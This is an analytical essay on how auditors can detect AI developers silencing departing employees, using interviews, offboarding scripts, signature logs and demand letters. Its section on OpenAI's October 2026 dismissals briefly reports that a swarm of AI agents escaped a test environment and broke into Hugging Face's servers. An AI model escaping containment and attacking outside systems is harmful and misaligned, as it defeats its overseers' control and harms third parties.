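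The notice warns solicitors against using an agreement, or an improper threat of litigation, to deter someone from reporting a crime, reporting misconduct to a regulator or making a disclosure that whistleblowing law protects. It also covers how solicitors treat the person asked to sign. Its examples of taking unfair advantage include putting undue pressure on someone who has no lawyer, setting oppressive and artificial time limits for a vulnerable person, and preventing a signer from keeping a copy of the agreement. A reviewer could not detect any of these from the clauses alone.

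It applies to in-house solicitors as well as those at law firms, so it would cover a solicitor at Google DeepMind in London who wrote to threaten a former researcher. It would not cover a personnel manager who made the same threat. A solicitor who ignores it risks disciplinary action, but it does not make an agreement void, so the leaver may still have to go to court to escape her promise. The warning about time limits might not help a well-paid researcher with her own lawyer, because a regulator might not regard her as vulnerable.

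### Disclosures to journalists and safety groups

Suppose Judith writes a memo about her team's delayed test results. If she sends it to the SEC because she thinks the company misled investors, her former employer cannot legally threaten her for it. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If she sends the same memo to a newspaper, or to a non-profit that studies AI risk, neither rule applies. Her former employer can threaten to enforce her contract, and she has to argue about what it means.

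American law protects some public statements, such as complaints about working conditions or unlawful acts in the workplace. British whistleblowing law goes a little further and can protect a disclosure to a journalist about a danger to health or safety. But the worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must usually have gone to the employer or a regulator first, or have a good reason not to. A researcher who only thinks her old team's tests were rushed would have trouble meeting those conditions.

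Two reasons to favour regulators are that they can receive a trade secret without publishing it and can check an accusation before it damages anyone. Whistleblower awards also encourage people to go to regulators. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to pay a man who had tipped off a journalist about possible foreign bribery. He had not given the SEC the same information until its investigation was well under way.

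The argument for reporting to regulators is weaker when no regulator is responsible for the problem, as when a developer breaks only its own safety policy. The people best able to understand Judith's memo may also work at a university or a non-profit. Congress could protect more reports. In October 2026, the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for it to pass an AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill senators introduced in 2025 covers reports to the government and within the company, so it would not help someone who went to the press.

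### What an auditor can borrow

An auditor can use the SEC's test without its limit on who receives the report. The auditor would then ask whether anyone acting for the company did something that would discourage a reasonable departing employee from lawfully raising a safety concern with anybody. The word "lawfully" matters because a company that warns someone not to publish its training code is protecting a real secret.

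The cases suggest that a threat counts even if the company never carries it out, so the auditor should count demand letters as well as lawsuits. The auditor can also follow Marrero in recording the promise and the attempt to enforce it as separate findings, because a company may have stopped offering a bad clause but still be sending letters about it under old agreements. The English notice adds specific signs to look for, such as an artificial deadline or a leaver who never received a copy of what she signed.

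Peirce's dissent is also a useful check on the auditor, who should be able to name, for each finding, the act, the person who did it and how it impeded the leaver. Judith's demand letter clearly meets this test, since the law firm told her to make no further comment of any kind. The Friday email probably meets it too, because it replaced a three-week deadline with one of four days. The eleven-day wait for her tender invitation doesn't meet it yet. Someone may have held the invitation back because she was a critic, or an administrator may have been waiting for a tax form.

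## What can interviews with former staff establish?

To find spoken warnings, an auditor has to ask the people who received them. Only two people heard the remark that linked Judith's shares to her paperwork, and the man who made it may have forgotten it. Interviews can also establish what a leaver believed when she signed, whom she felt able to ask for advice, and what she later decided not to say. They are poor evidence of the employer's motives. Judith can report that her tender invitation came eleven days late, but she doesn't know why.

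One good interview can show that something happened once. To estimate how often it happened, the auditor has to choose interviewees carefully and keep track of who refuses.

### Whom to ask

The list of leavers should come from payroll, because payroll staff have to process a final payment for everyone. A manager asked to suggest "a few people who left recently" will probably name those who left on good terms, if only because he still has their contact details. But payroll records may leave out contractors, and staff of a foreign subsidiary may be on a separate system. Comparing the list with the equity records should turn up some of the missing names.

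Two years of departures is a reasonable period to cover. Judith's demand letter arrived almost a year after she resigned, so an auditor who spoke to people only within a month of their leaving would have heard about the Friday deadline but nothing that came later.

If only 40 people left in that time, the auditor can invite them all. One person could do 40 hour-long interviews and write up the notes in perhaps three weeks. At a larger company, the auditor can draw names at random, then add everyone from the small groups where pressure seems most likely, such as safety researchers, dismissed staff and people who declined to sign. The auditor should report the added interviews separately, because including them with the random sample would make pressure look more common than it is.

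The company needs to hand over contact details for everybody, but it doesn't need to know who replies. If data protection law stops it from sharing private addresses, it can forward the auditor's invitation to the whole list and let people reply directly to the auditor.

### Permission to talk

Judith's non-disparagement clause makes no exception for auditors, and whistleblowing law would protect her no more for talking to an outside auditor than for talking to a newspaper. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, California's protection against dismissal doesn't cover disclosures to "private third parties or the press", and an outside auditor is a private third party. Judith can no longer be dismissed, but criticizing her former employer to an auditor could still breach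 her contract.

The developer therefore has to give permission in writing before the interviews start. A useful waiver would do several things:

- cover every promise the leaver has made to the company or its affiliates, including mutual clauses and promises to hide an agreement's existence;
- let her show the interviewer the papers and messages from her departure;
- commit the company not to sue her, recover severance or exclude her from a share sale because of what she says;
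- take effect without her having to apply for it or tell anyone that she is using it.

An officer with authority over equity should sign it, since a promise from the personnel department might not bind the people who run tender offers.

The waiver can exclude trade secrets, because an interview about offboarding rarely needs them. Internal documents are a harder case. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, the former researcher mrinank names two documents he wrote and would like to share but can't because of confidentiality agreements. One is about strengthening the company's safety mission through internal transparency and accountability, which an auditor might well want to read. The waiver could let interviewees name such documents so that the auditor can request them from the company. The auditor would request each document along with a batch of others to avoid exposing the person who mentioned it.

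Anthropic's 2024 statement that signers could reveal their agreements is a partial precedent. In it, McCandlish invited anyone with concerns about an agreement to email the company's personnel department. That helps someone who is willing to ask for a release, but is less useful to someone who doesn't want the company to know she is thinking of talking. This is a good reason to send the waiver to all 40 people at once.

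A developer may have a good reason for refusing to sign, such as a lawsuit with one former employee, but in that case it can exclude that dispute and release everyone else. If it still refuses, the auditor should report the refusal and treat the interviews that follow as incomplete.

### The conversation

The interviewer should not work for the developer or for a law firm that drafts its exit papers or sends its demand letters. The developer will probably still pay for the work. Fixing the fee in advance and letting the interviewer report to the board without management's approval would reduce the temptation to please the developer.

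Open questions come first because a specific question can suggest its own answer. If the interviewer begins with "Did anyone threaten your equity?", Judith may say no, since the man from personnel was perfectly polite. Another leaver, who has read about OpenAI, may say yes on the strength of an equally vague remark. Eight questions, in this order, would cover all four kinds of pressure:

1. What happened between the day you gave notice, or heard that you had lost your job, and your most recent contact with the company?
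2. What did the company ask you to sign, and how did you find out how long you had?
3. Did you ask for more time, or for different terms? What answer did you get?
4. What did anyone tell you about your shares, as nearly as you can remember the words, and what did you take it to mean?
5. When your former colleagues have had a chance to sell shares, have you had the same chance at the same time?
6. Whom did you feel free to talk to about the papers, and what gave you that impression?
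7. Has the company or a lawyer contacted you about anything you have said or might say? What did you do next?
8. Without telling me any secrets, is there a safety concern that you would have raised with someone and didn't? What stopped you?

The fourth question covers both what the leaver was told and what they took it to mean. Judith would answer that he said the equity team would be in touch "once we have your paperwork", and that she took this to mean she would get no shares unless she signed. The first part is evidence about the company's conduct and the second about its effect. If ten leavers report the same words but only two felt threatened, the company has a wording problem that it can fix quickly.

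Only the eighth question is directly about safety. People may overstate in their answers what they would have said if they had been free to speak, because it is flattering to think they would have spoken up. The interviewer can check this by asking whether they had drafted anything, turned down an invitation or spoken to a lawyer about it. Judith turned down two invitations, and the emails would show when.

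After each answer, the interviewer asks whether the former employee has any messages from the time. Suppose Judith texted her sister on the evening of her exit meeting that personnel seemed to be holding her shares until she signed. The text doesn't prove what personnel told her, but it does show how she understood it before she had any quarrel with the company. Many employees lose access to their work email on their last day, so private texts may be the only messages they still have.

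Protecting identities is difficult when only 40 people left. Anyone at the company would recognize "a safety researcher who resigned in March," and if the report quotes a remark someone made to her, the exact words could reveal to that person that she was the source. The interviewer can report totals, merge small teams and let each person check any passage that draws on their interview. The interviewer should keep names in a separate file from the notes and should not promise absolute secrecy, because a court could order her to produce the notes.

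### How the company's own exit interviews compare

Most employers already interview people who leave, and a developer may offer those records instead. Exit interviews cost very little, almost everyone attends them, and memories are still fresh.

People are less frank in exit interviews than they are later. *A Study of Exit Interviews* (Zarandona and Camuso, 1985) compared the reasons employees gave on leaving with those they gave 18 months later. At the exit interview, 38% blamed pay and benefits and 4% blamed their supervisor. In the follow-up, 12% blamed pay and benefits and 24% blamed their supervisor. The study is old, and the later answers aren't necessarily the true ones, since someone who has found a better-paid job may have stopped thinking about the old salary. But a sixfold rise in complaints about supervisors is hard to explain by memory alone. Departing employees want a good reference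 and have little to gain from criticising a manager they may meet again.

People leaving an AI developer have another reason to be tactful if they think the company controls when they can sell their shares. Judith's exit meeting also took place before her agreement arrived, so she could not have discussed the four-day deadline there. The person taking notes was the one who had made the remark about her paperwork.

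### What twelve interviews can miss

Suppose that 40 people left during the period and that managers warned ten of them about their equity. An auditor without time for 40 interviews chooses 12 people at random. The chance that the first is one of the 30 who received no warning is 30/40. If so, the chance for the second is 29/39, and so on down to 19/29 for the twelfth. The chance of missing all ten is the product:

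30/40 × 29/39 × … × 19/29 ≈ 0.015

Twelve interviews would therefore miss the practice completely only about 1.5% of the time, provided that everyone agrees to talk and answers honestly.

Now suppose that five of the ten refuse to take part and the auditor draws the 12 from the other 35:

30/35 × 29/34 × … × 19/24 ≈ 0.104

The chance of missing the practice is now about 10%, nearly seven times as high as before, although the auditor has done the same number of interviews. That chance rises quickly if more of the ten refuse.

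| Warned leavers who refuse | Warned leavers still in the pool | Chance that 12 interviews miss them all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 40 | 1.5% |
| Five | 5 of 35 | 10% |
| Eight | 2 of 32 | 38% |
| All ten | 0 of 30 | 100% |

Refusals also distort the estimate when the auditor does find warnings. Managers warned ten of the 40 leavers, or 25%, but only five of the 35 who were willing to talk, or 14%. An auditor who applied the lower rate to all 40 would estimate that managers had warned roughly six people. More interviews with willing leavers would not correct this. If the auditor spoke to all 35 and heard about five warnings, the auditor could conclude only that managers had warned between five and ten people, because nobody knows what happened to the five who refused.

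The example is too neat in having only the warned people refuse, but the direction is realistic. A leaver who signed nothing and holds no equity can talk to an auditor without worry, while one who signed a secrecy clause, heard that her shares depended on it and is waiting for the next tender offer has strong reasons to ignore the auditor's email. Interviews are therefore likely to miss the people who could describe the strictest terms.

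This bias is stronger in public testimony. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views when Mills interviewed him, and he had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. An auditor who relied on volunteers would hear from many people in Coxon's position and very few with a large holding and a strict agreement.

The auditor can partly check for the bias by using company records to compare the people who refused with those who took part. If four of the five refusers had signed secrecy clauses, against eight of the 35 participants, the missing interviews probably matter. If the refusers resemble the participants, some of them may just be busy. The auditor can also ask for a smaller commitment, since someone who won't do an interview may still answer one question through her lawyer, such as whether anybody mentioned her equity before she signed.

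Random sampling can also easily miss pressure that the company applies only to a few critics. If managers had warned two of the 40, 12 random interviews would miss both about 48% of the time, even if nobody refused. This is the main reason to invite everyone, or at least to add the groups most likely to say something awkward for the company.

### Grudges, faulty memories and shared stories

A developer that dislikes the findings will probably question the witnesses' motives first. Some former staff are angry, particularly if the company dismissed them, and angry people may be more willing to be interviewed. The interviewer can limit this bias by asking for details that someone else could check, such as the date of a meeting or the wording of an email. A forwarded email can be accurate even if the person who sent it holds a grudge. The pressure that witnesses describe may also have caused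 their anger, in which case discounting angry witnesses would mean discounting the people it affected most.

Former staff can also be biased in the company's favour. Someone with $2 million of its shares loses money if a critical audit lowers the price, and someone hoping to be rehired has a reason to speak well of it. The interviewer should ask every witness, not only the critics, about equity and any dispute with the company.

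Memory is a more serious problem. Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in a junior role, published *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* in October 2026, about events between October 2022 and May 2023. Vendrov (2026) warns readers that he wrote down very little at the time and gives the gist of conversations, not the exact words. He remembers the emotionally intense moments best. If other former staff are like him, they will remember a frightening remark about their shares better than a dull email stating a deadline. Interviews would then be fairly good for finding equity warnings but poor for finding short deadlines, though the deadlines usually leave a written record.

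One scene in the memoir is close to what an auditor would listen for. A recruiter asks Vendrov whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, adding that all the co-founders have done so. He finds it "a bit ambiguous" whether the job offer depends on his agreeing, and he agrees. This happened during hiring, not offboarding, and he doesn't claim that anyone threatened him. But he separates what the recruiter asked from his own uncertainty about what it meant, as the two parts of the fourth question ask a leaver to do. The recruiter may not have meant to imply a condition. Vendrov also quotes a journal he kept at the time, and those entries deserve more weight than dialogue he reconstructed three years later.

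The memoir also shows that witnesses may leave things out. Vendrov chose intense personal moments partly because he thought he could share them without violating the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Readers therefore learn about his sleepless nights and the view from his desk, and presumably less about whatever he thought the agreements covered. Nothing suggests that Anthropic asked him to cut anything. He decided for himself what to leave out, based on the spirit of the agreements and not just their wording, and readers can't tell what he omitted. A willing witness could do the same in an interview, so the interviewer should ask at the end whether she has held anything back because of a promise, even if she won't say what.

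Friends who left together may also have told each other the same story until they all remember it. If five people describe a colleague who lost her shares for refusing to sign, they may each have witnessed it or all be repeating one rumour. The auditor can usually find out by asking each of them, "How do you know?" If all five heard it from the same former colleague, the auditor should count it as one report and follow it up. The rumour still matters, because the five may have signed because they believed it. The company may even have known about the rumour and left it uncorrected, which the auditor could ask about separately.

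Fear is the hardest of these problems to solve, because a waiver removes only the fear of legal action. A former employee may also worry about her next job, since AI safety is a small field and the interviewer might know her new manager. She may want to protect a friend who still works at the company and told her something in confidence. The interviewer can offer a call outside working hours, take notes by hand instead of recording, and let her withdraw an answer afterwards. Some people will still decline, as they are entitled to, and the auditor should count them without guessing at their reasons.

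### When current staff talk to reviewers

An auditor will also want to speak to people who still work at the company, such as the personnel staff who run exit meetings and researchers who are thinking of resigning. They have more to lose than former staff. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) consider how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own safety rules. They list self-censorship by employees among the practical obstacles, though they note that other industries have the same problem. They also cite research suggesting that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior management. Both can happen in one company, since a researcher might welcome questions about the tests but say nothing about her own manager.

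The cheapest form of review that Homewood and colleagues describe uses only structural information, such as published policies and organisation charts. The next level adds staff interviews. A developer that chose the cheapest form would avoid the problem of self-censorship because the review would include no interviews.

Some of the paper's precautions against leaks and delays could make staff more guarded. It proposes an internal liaison to coordinate the review, an audit trail of what the reviewer looks at and, for the most sensitive material, escorts. Developers have grounds for caution, since a reviewer who sees security arrangements could misuse that knowledge. The paper mentions an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. But if the liaison also books the interviews, the company knows who talked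 and for how long. The simplest solution is for the liaison to arrange access to documents while the reviewer contacts people directly.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI then let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spend six days examining internal records about the attack. METR is a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. METR's technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher.

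At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, and each gave a separate account on X.

According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it had dismissed him "because of the way I communicated with METR". He added, "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni described an exit call in which the company complained of too much talk with outside safety organisations. Balesni took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an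 executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. That would explain why she still had the access, but it does not establish whether she used it.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Huo that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. However, the phrase "went beyond" does not rule out that contact with an evaluator was part of the case.

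Press reports of the suspected leak are more specific than OpenAI has been. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspicion that the researchers passed model designs to an outside expert over Signal, a private messaging service, and reports their denial. Nolan relays a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Most companies would consider dismissing staff who sent that kind of material outside approved channels, whatever those staff thought about safety. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can be sincere about safety and still break an information policy, and a company can enforce a real policy more eagerly against people it finds troublesome.

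Staff who may have to talk to the next reviewer must decide how to do so before the dispute is resolved. Korbak's contact with METR was an official part of his job, and he says he still doesn't know which message or remark was the problem. If he is right, his successor doesn't know either. A prudent successor would answer only what the reviewer asks, avoid unrecorded calls and have a company lawyer in the room. The reviewer would then learn less, even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for all three dismissals.

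The three former employees' letter describes colleagues as "afraid to speak" and says the terminations are "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They are well placed to hear from friends inside, but they are also defending their reputations, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside evaluators, and one of its research leaders strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations in an internal memo.

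Former staff are safer than Korbak's successor because OpenAI can't dismiss them, so the effect on them would be indirect. For example, someone who left in 2025 may know about an equity warning only because a current employee mentioned it, and she may now think that repeating it could get him fired.

OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without discussing the three cases in public. It could give every employee who deals with a reviewer a page explaining what they may share, which channels to use and whom to ask when unsure. It could also let an independent person examine the evidence in confidence and confirm whether other employees who shared similar material kept their jobs. Outsiders don't know what information the three allegedly mishandled or who received it. METR declined to comment to Huo. There is also no public figure for how many OpenAI employees agreed to speak to reviewers before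 October, so outsiders would struggle to detect even a sharp fall since then.

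## What do offboarding scripts, emails and enforcement records show?

Company records cover everyone who left, including people who declined an interview. They also date from the departure itself, so details such as deadlines don't depend on anyone's memory. Their main weakness is that the company keeps them and usually decides which ones an auditor sees.

US prosecutors have the same difficulty when they judge whether a company under investigation followed its own rules. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions they may ask, including whether the company uses "practices that tend to chill" reports of misconduct. This edition still guides prosecutors' assessments, according to Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential*, and a memo on AI supplemented it on 3 December 2026. The department's antitrust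 division has a question closer to offboarding, about whether companies use or enforce non-disclosure agreements in a way that deters whistleblowers, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *DOJ Releases Updated Antitrust Compliance Program Guidance*.

Prosecutors wrote these questions for criminal cases, and a developer can refuse to answer them when an auditor asks. They are still a useful model because many concern what staff did, not just what a policy required.

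### Scripts and templates

The auditor should request everything that tells staff what to say to a leaver. That includes talking points for exit meetings, template emails, saved replies in the personnel team's ticketing system, and the instructions given to any chatbot that answers leavers' questions. For each version, the auditor needs to know who wrote it, who approved it and when staff began using it.

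The man who met Judith, the fictional researcher, had a page of talking points. If "once we have your paperwork" is on that page, somebody approved it, and most people who left that year probably heard something similar. If it isn't, he may have improvised or learned the line from an earlier version of the page, and the auditor has to read the earlier versions to find out.

Edits to an offboarding script can be more informative than its current text. Suppose a developer deleted a sentence about equity from its script in late May 2024, when OpenAI's exit papers were in the news. The deletion is to the company's credit, but it also shows what staff had been telling departing employees until then. The auditor should ask whether anyone wrote to employees who had already left to correct what they were told.

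The Justice Department also asks what training a company has given its "key gatekeepers", such as people with approval authority. For an exit script, the gatekeeper is whoever signs it off. That person's comments on a draft can show what they were thinking. A comment such as "This isn't true, take it out" is evidence that the control works, while "Can we say this on the phone instead?" is evidence that the approver wanted to avoid a written record.

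An offboarding script shows only what the company told its staff to say. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs in Criminal Antitrust Investigations* (2024) warns prosecutors about "paper programs", compliance programs that exist only in writing. An auditor can check for one by comparing the template with a sample of the covering emails that staff sent.

Spoken scripts are harder to test. The auditor could play a departing employee in a mock exit meeting and ask what will happen to her shares. Personnel staff will be more careful than usual, but someone who believes that employees must sign to keep their shares will probably still say so.

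A company may also have written its script just after agreeing to the audit, so the auditor should check the file's creation date. Some small developers will have no script. That isn't evidence of pressure, but it means each manager decides what to tell departing employees.

### Emails and chats

The best place to start reading these records is the first message in which a departing employee asked for more time, legal advice or different terms. Until then, the company has mostly sent her standard text. Someone then has to decide how to answer her, and the reply may be the first thing anyone wrote specifically for her.

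The auditor should read the whole thread, including the messages Judith never saw. She waited two days for a reply that answered neither of her questions, about regulators and about her shares. She would have received the same email whether the administrator had forwarded her questions to a lawyer, who wrote back that of course she could talk to a regulator, or had asked three colleagues and heard nothing. In the first case, the company knew the answer to her question about regulators and didn't tell her.

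If 40 leavers each exchanged 15 messages with the company, one person could read all 600 in a few days. Searches are more useful for internal messages, of which there may be hundreds of thousands. Sensible terms include "equity", "vested", "deadline", "extension", "release", "tender" and "paperwork". At an AI developer, "release" will mostly find messages about releasing models, so the auditor should combine it with a leaver's name or search only the mailboxes of personnel, legal and equity staff.

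Searches also miss tactful pressure. The message telling Judith that her eligibility was "under review" might contain none of those words. To estimate how much a search has missed, the auditor can read a random sample of the messages it did not find. If the search left 5,000 messages unread and four out of a sample of 200 contain pressure, the estimate for the rest is:

5,000 × 4/200 = 100

With only four examples the estimate is rough, but it is high enough to justify adding new terms and searching again.

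A language model could read all 5,000 messages. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests using AI to summarise material that a company considers too sensitive to share directly. At an AI developer, however, the model might be the company's own. The auditor can first test the model by mixing in 30 messages whose contents are known, ten of them threatening, and counting how many of the ten it finds.

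An email proves what someone wrote on a particular day, but it is weaker evidence of what the company usually does. This was the difficulty with the two emails that leaked from OpenAI. Counting how often the company granted similar requests helps show its usual practice. If eight departing employees asked for another week and seven got it, the one refusal needs explaining, but refusing is not the company's normal practice. If all eight received a refusal in the same words, somebody probably wrote a template.

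### Signature logs

Online signing services usually log when a document was sent, opened and signed, and when its link expires. The auditor should ask for an export covering all exit papers, including those that expired or that the company cancelled, with a copy of each version. Unsigned papers are particularly useful because they help to identify people who refused.

Here is an invented log for Judith and four other leavers. Each of their agreements gives them 21 days to decide.

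| Leaver | First sent | Link expires | Sent again | Signed | Days from first sending | Days from last sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judith | 16 March | 6 April | – | 20 March | 4 | 4 |
| Paul | 1 April | 8 April | – | 8 April | 7 | 7 |
| Anneke | 4 May | 11 May | 12 May, expires 19 May | 18 May | 14 | 6 |
| Rashid | 1 June | 22 June | – | 19 June | 18 | 18 |
| Colette | 6 July | 27 July | 24 July, expires 27 July | 27 July | 21 | 3 |

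Neither of the last two columns is right for everyone. What matters is how long each person had the terms that she eventually signed:

real signing time = date signed − date the company first sent those terms

The company sent Anneke the same document twice because the first link had expired, so her signing time runs from the first sending on 4 May and comes to 14 days. Colette's second document contained a new non-disparagement clause, so her time runs from the second sending on 24 July and comes to three days. The five signing times are therefore 4, 7, 14, 18 and 3 days, with a median of 7. An auditor who counted from the first sending in every case would get a median of 14 days and think Colette had used her full three weeks.

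The log also records that Paul's and Anneke's links closed after seven days, although their contracts allowed 21. Somebody may have chosen seven days to hurry them, or left the software on its default setting. Carelessness seems more likely, because Anneke got a new link the next day.

Judith's log entry looks fine because her link stayed open for the full 21 days, but the covering email put pressure on her. The auditor therefore has to read the log alongside the messages. Rashid may have received a similar email and ignored it. The log can also make the pressure on someone who signed within the hour look greater than it was, if a manager had emailed her a draft two weeks earlier.

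### Letters, invoices and equity entries

Companies rarely sue people who have already given in. Suppose, again with invented figures, that over two years a developer's lawyers phoned nine former employees about possible breaches, wrote to six of them, began arbitration against one and sued nobody. A log of lawsuits would be empty, and a file of demand letters would omit the three people who gave in on the phone.

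The auditor therefore needs several kinds of record:

| Record | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | The threat, the demand and the recipient | The lawyer may have threatened more by telephone |
| Drafts never sent | That someone considered a threat | The company may have thought better of it, or read the draft to the leaver on a call |
| Instructions to outside lawyers | What the company hoped to achieve | Legal privilege usually covers them, so the auditor may learn only the date |
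| Lawyers' invoices | When a lawyer worked on the matter, and for how long | In-house lawyers don't send invoices, and some entries are as vague as "employment advice" |
| Call notes | That a lawyer mentioned a claim | The note gives one side's version |
| Equity entries | Whether the company cancelled units or delayed a sale | A threat that worked leaves no cancellation |

Law firm invoices are the best check on whether the file of demand letters is complete. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to ask how a company paid for its misconduct. That question is mainly meant to find bribes, but it also applies to demand letters, which cost money too. The auditor can find every payment to a law firm in the accounts and match the work on former employees to the letters the company has handed over. If eight invoices mention a letter to a former employee and the file contains six letters, the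 company should explain the other two, which may be unsent drafts.

Equity records can show whether the company carried out a threat. If the software keeps a history of changes, an auditor could find out who marked Judith "under review" before the tender offer, when, and whether they gave a reason. If the reason given was a missing tax form, the auditor can check whether everyone else without that form also waited. If 12 others lacked it and received their invitations on the Monday, the missing form doesn't explain why Judith had to wait.

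### Traces of spoken warnings

A remark in a meeting often leaves written traces. The calendar entry gives the date, the length and who was there, and an unexpected lawyer on the list is worth asking about. Afterwards someone may write "as discussed" in an email, record the conversation in a personnel ticket, or message a colleague that "she's pushing back, so I mentioned the tender". Managers sometimes receive notes before a difficult meeting, and software may have transcribed a video call.

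The signature log can also help an auditor judge whether a phone call affected a leaver's decision to sign. Suppose a leaver has ignored her papers for nine days. A manager calls her at 3:00 p.m., they talk for 15 minutes, and she signs at 3:40. The call probably affected her decision, but the auditor can't tell how from the records. The manager may have threatened her with the loss of her shares or answered a question about tax, so the auditor has to ask them both.

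Patterns can also point to a particular manager. Suppose that ten of the 40 leavers signed within two days, and that all five people who had exit meetings with one manager were among them. If managers made no difference, the chance of this would be:

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.0004

The probability of this happening by chance for any one manager is about 1 in 2,600. But an auditor who compares eight managers, each with five leavers, has eight chances to find such a coincidence, so the probability of finding at least one is about 1 in 330. The pattern still deserves attention, although it may have an innocent cause. For instance, this manager may handle redundancies, and people who have just lost their jobs may need the money sooner.

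Company records will not show a warning if a founder calls a departing employee on a personal phone, says it would be a shame if her shares got complicated, and never mentions it again. The lack of a record is therefore not evidence that the call didn't happen, and the auditor has to rely on interviews.

### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer when their purpose is legal advice. A related rule protects papers that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Together they cover many of the records an auditor would most like to read, such as the instructions behind a demand letter. Developers have a good reason to refuse access, because in the United States a company that shows legal advice to an outsider usually loses the right to withhold it from others, including former employees who sue the company.

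Prosecutors deal with privilege by asking for facts. Sally Yates, then a senior Justice Department official, said in remarks quoted by the National Law Review that "legal advice is privileged. Facts are not." The department's manual, as quoted in Chambers' *Balancing Act*, tells prosecutors not to ask companies to waive privilege. A company that wants credit for cooperating still has to hand over all the relevant facts.

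An auditor can make the same distinction. For each former employee whom the company or its lawyers contacted about a possible breach, the auditor can ask for the date, the clause, the demand and what the recipient did next. These facts aren't legal advice, so privilege doesn't cover them. It doesn't cover the letters either, because the company sent them to the other side. If the company withholds a document, it can list the date, author, recipients and general subject, as it would in a lawsuit.

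Such a list may show that the company has claimed privilege too broadly. Copying a lawyer into a personnel manager's email about a Friday deadline doesn't make the email legal advice. If half the offboarding emails are on the list, the company could hire an independent lawyer to recheck a sample. She would be acting as the company's lawyer, so her reading the emails should not waive privilege. She would tell the auditor only how many of them the company had wrongly labelled as privileged.

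The company's lawyers may already have interviewed the man from personnel. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the manual does not require companies to produce notes of such interviews. A developer could reasonably withhold the notes from an auditor too, but the auditor should still be able to ask him the same questions.

A prosecutor can offer leniency in return for facts. An auditor has much less leverage, because a developer that refuses to cooperate may lose only a favourable paragraph in the report.

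### Employee privacy

Offboarding files contain medical details, performance reviews and reasons for dismissal, and many former employees would not want a stranger to read them. The law also restricts what an employer may share. For example, a company with staff in London needs a lawful basis under British data protection law to share their personal data with an auditor, and should share no more than the audit requires.

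Most of the tests don't need names, so the company can replace each name with a code and remove medical and disciplinary details before the auditor sees the records. Each person's code has to be the same in the emails, the signature log and the equity records so that the auditor can follow one departure through all three. For sensitive threads, Homewood and colleagues mention document review rooms, where a reviewer reads files without taking them away. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see some material, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. An auditor who signs one should make sure it still allows them to publish the findings, including unfavourable ones.

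Some companies will cite privacy law as a reason to share nothing. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to ask a company that relies on foreign law what its conclusion is based on, and how it has protected its compliance programme while obeying that law. An auditor can ask for the same explanation in writing. A company that has identified a real restriction can usually name the rule and suggest another way to provide the information.

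Privacy law can also help an auditor. In Britain and California, former employees can generally ask a large employer for the personal data it holds about them, with exceptions such as legal advice. They could request emails about themselves and pass them on to the auditor. But the company would then know that they were looking, and some won't want to take that risk.

### Deleted messages and personal phones

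Many companies delete chats after a few months to save storage and limit what hackers or opposing lawyers could obtain. Suppose a developer deletes them after 90 days, and its 40 departures were spread evenly over two years. The number of people whose exit chats still exist would be:

40 × 90/730 ≈ 5

An auditor who searched those chats and found nothing would have evidence about five departures, not 40, and should report the smaller number.

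The Justice Department asks which deletion settings each channel has and why the company chose them. An auditor should also ask when they were last changed. A 90-day limit from 2022 is probably routine, but one introduced a week after the company agreed to the audit is suspicious. The auditor should ask the company to suspend deletion before they discuss which records the audit will cover. Some older material will survive with, for example, the signing service, the outside law firm or the leavers.

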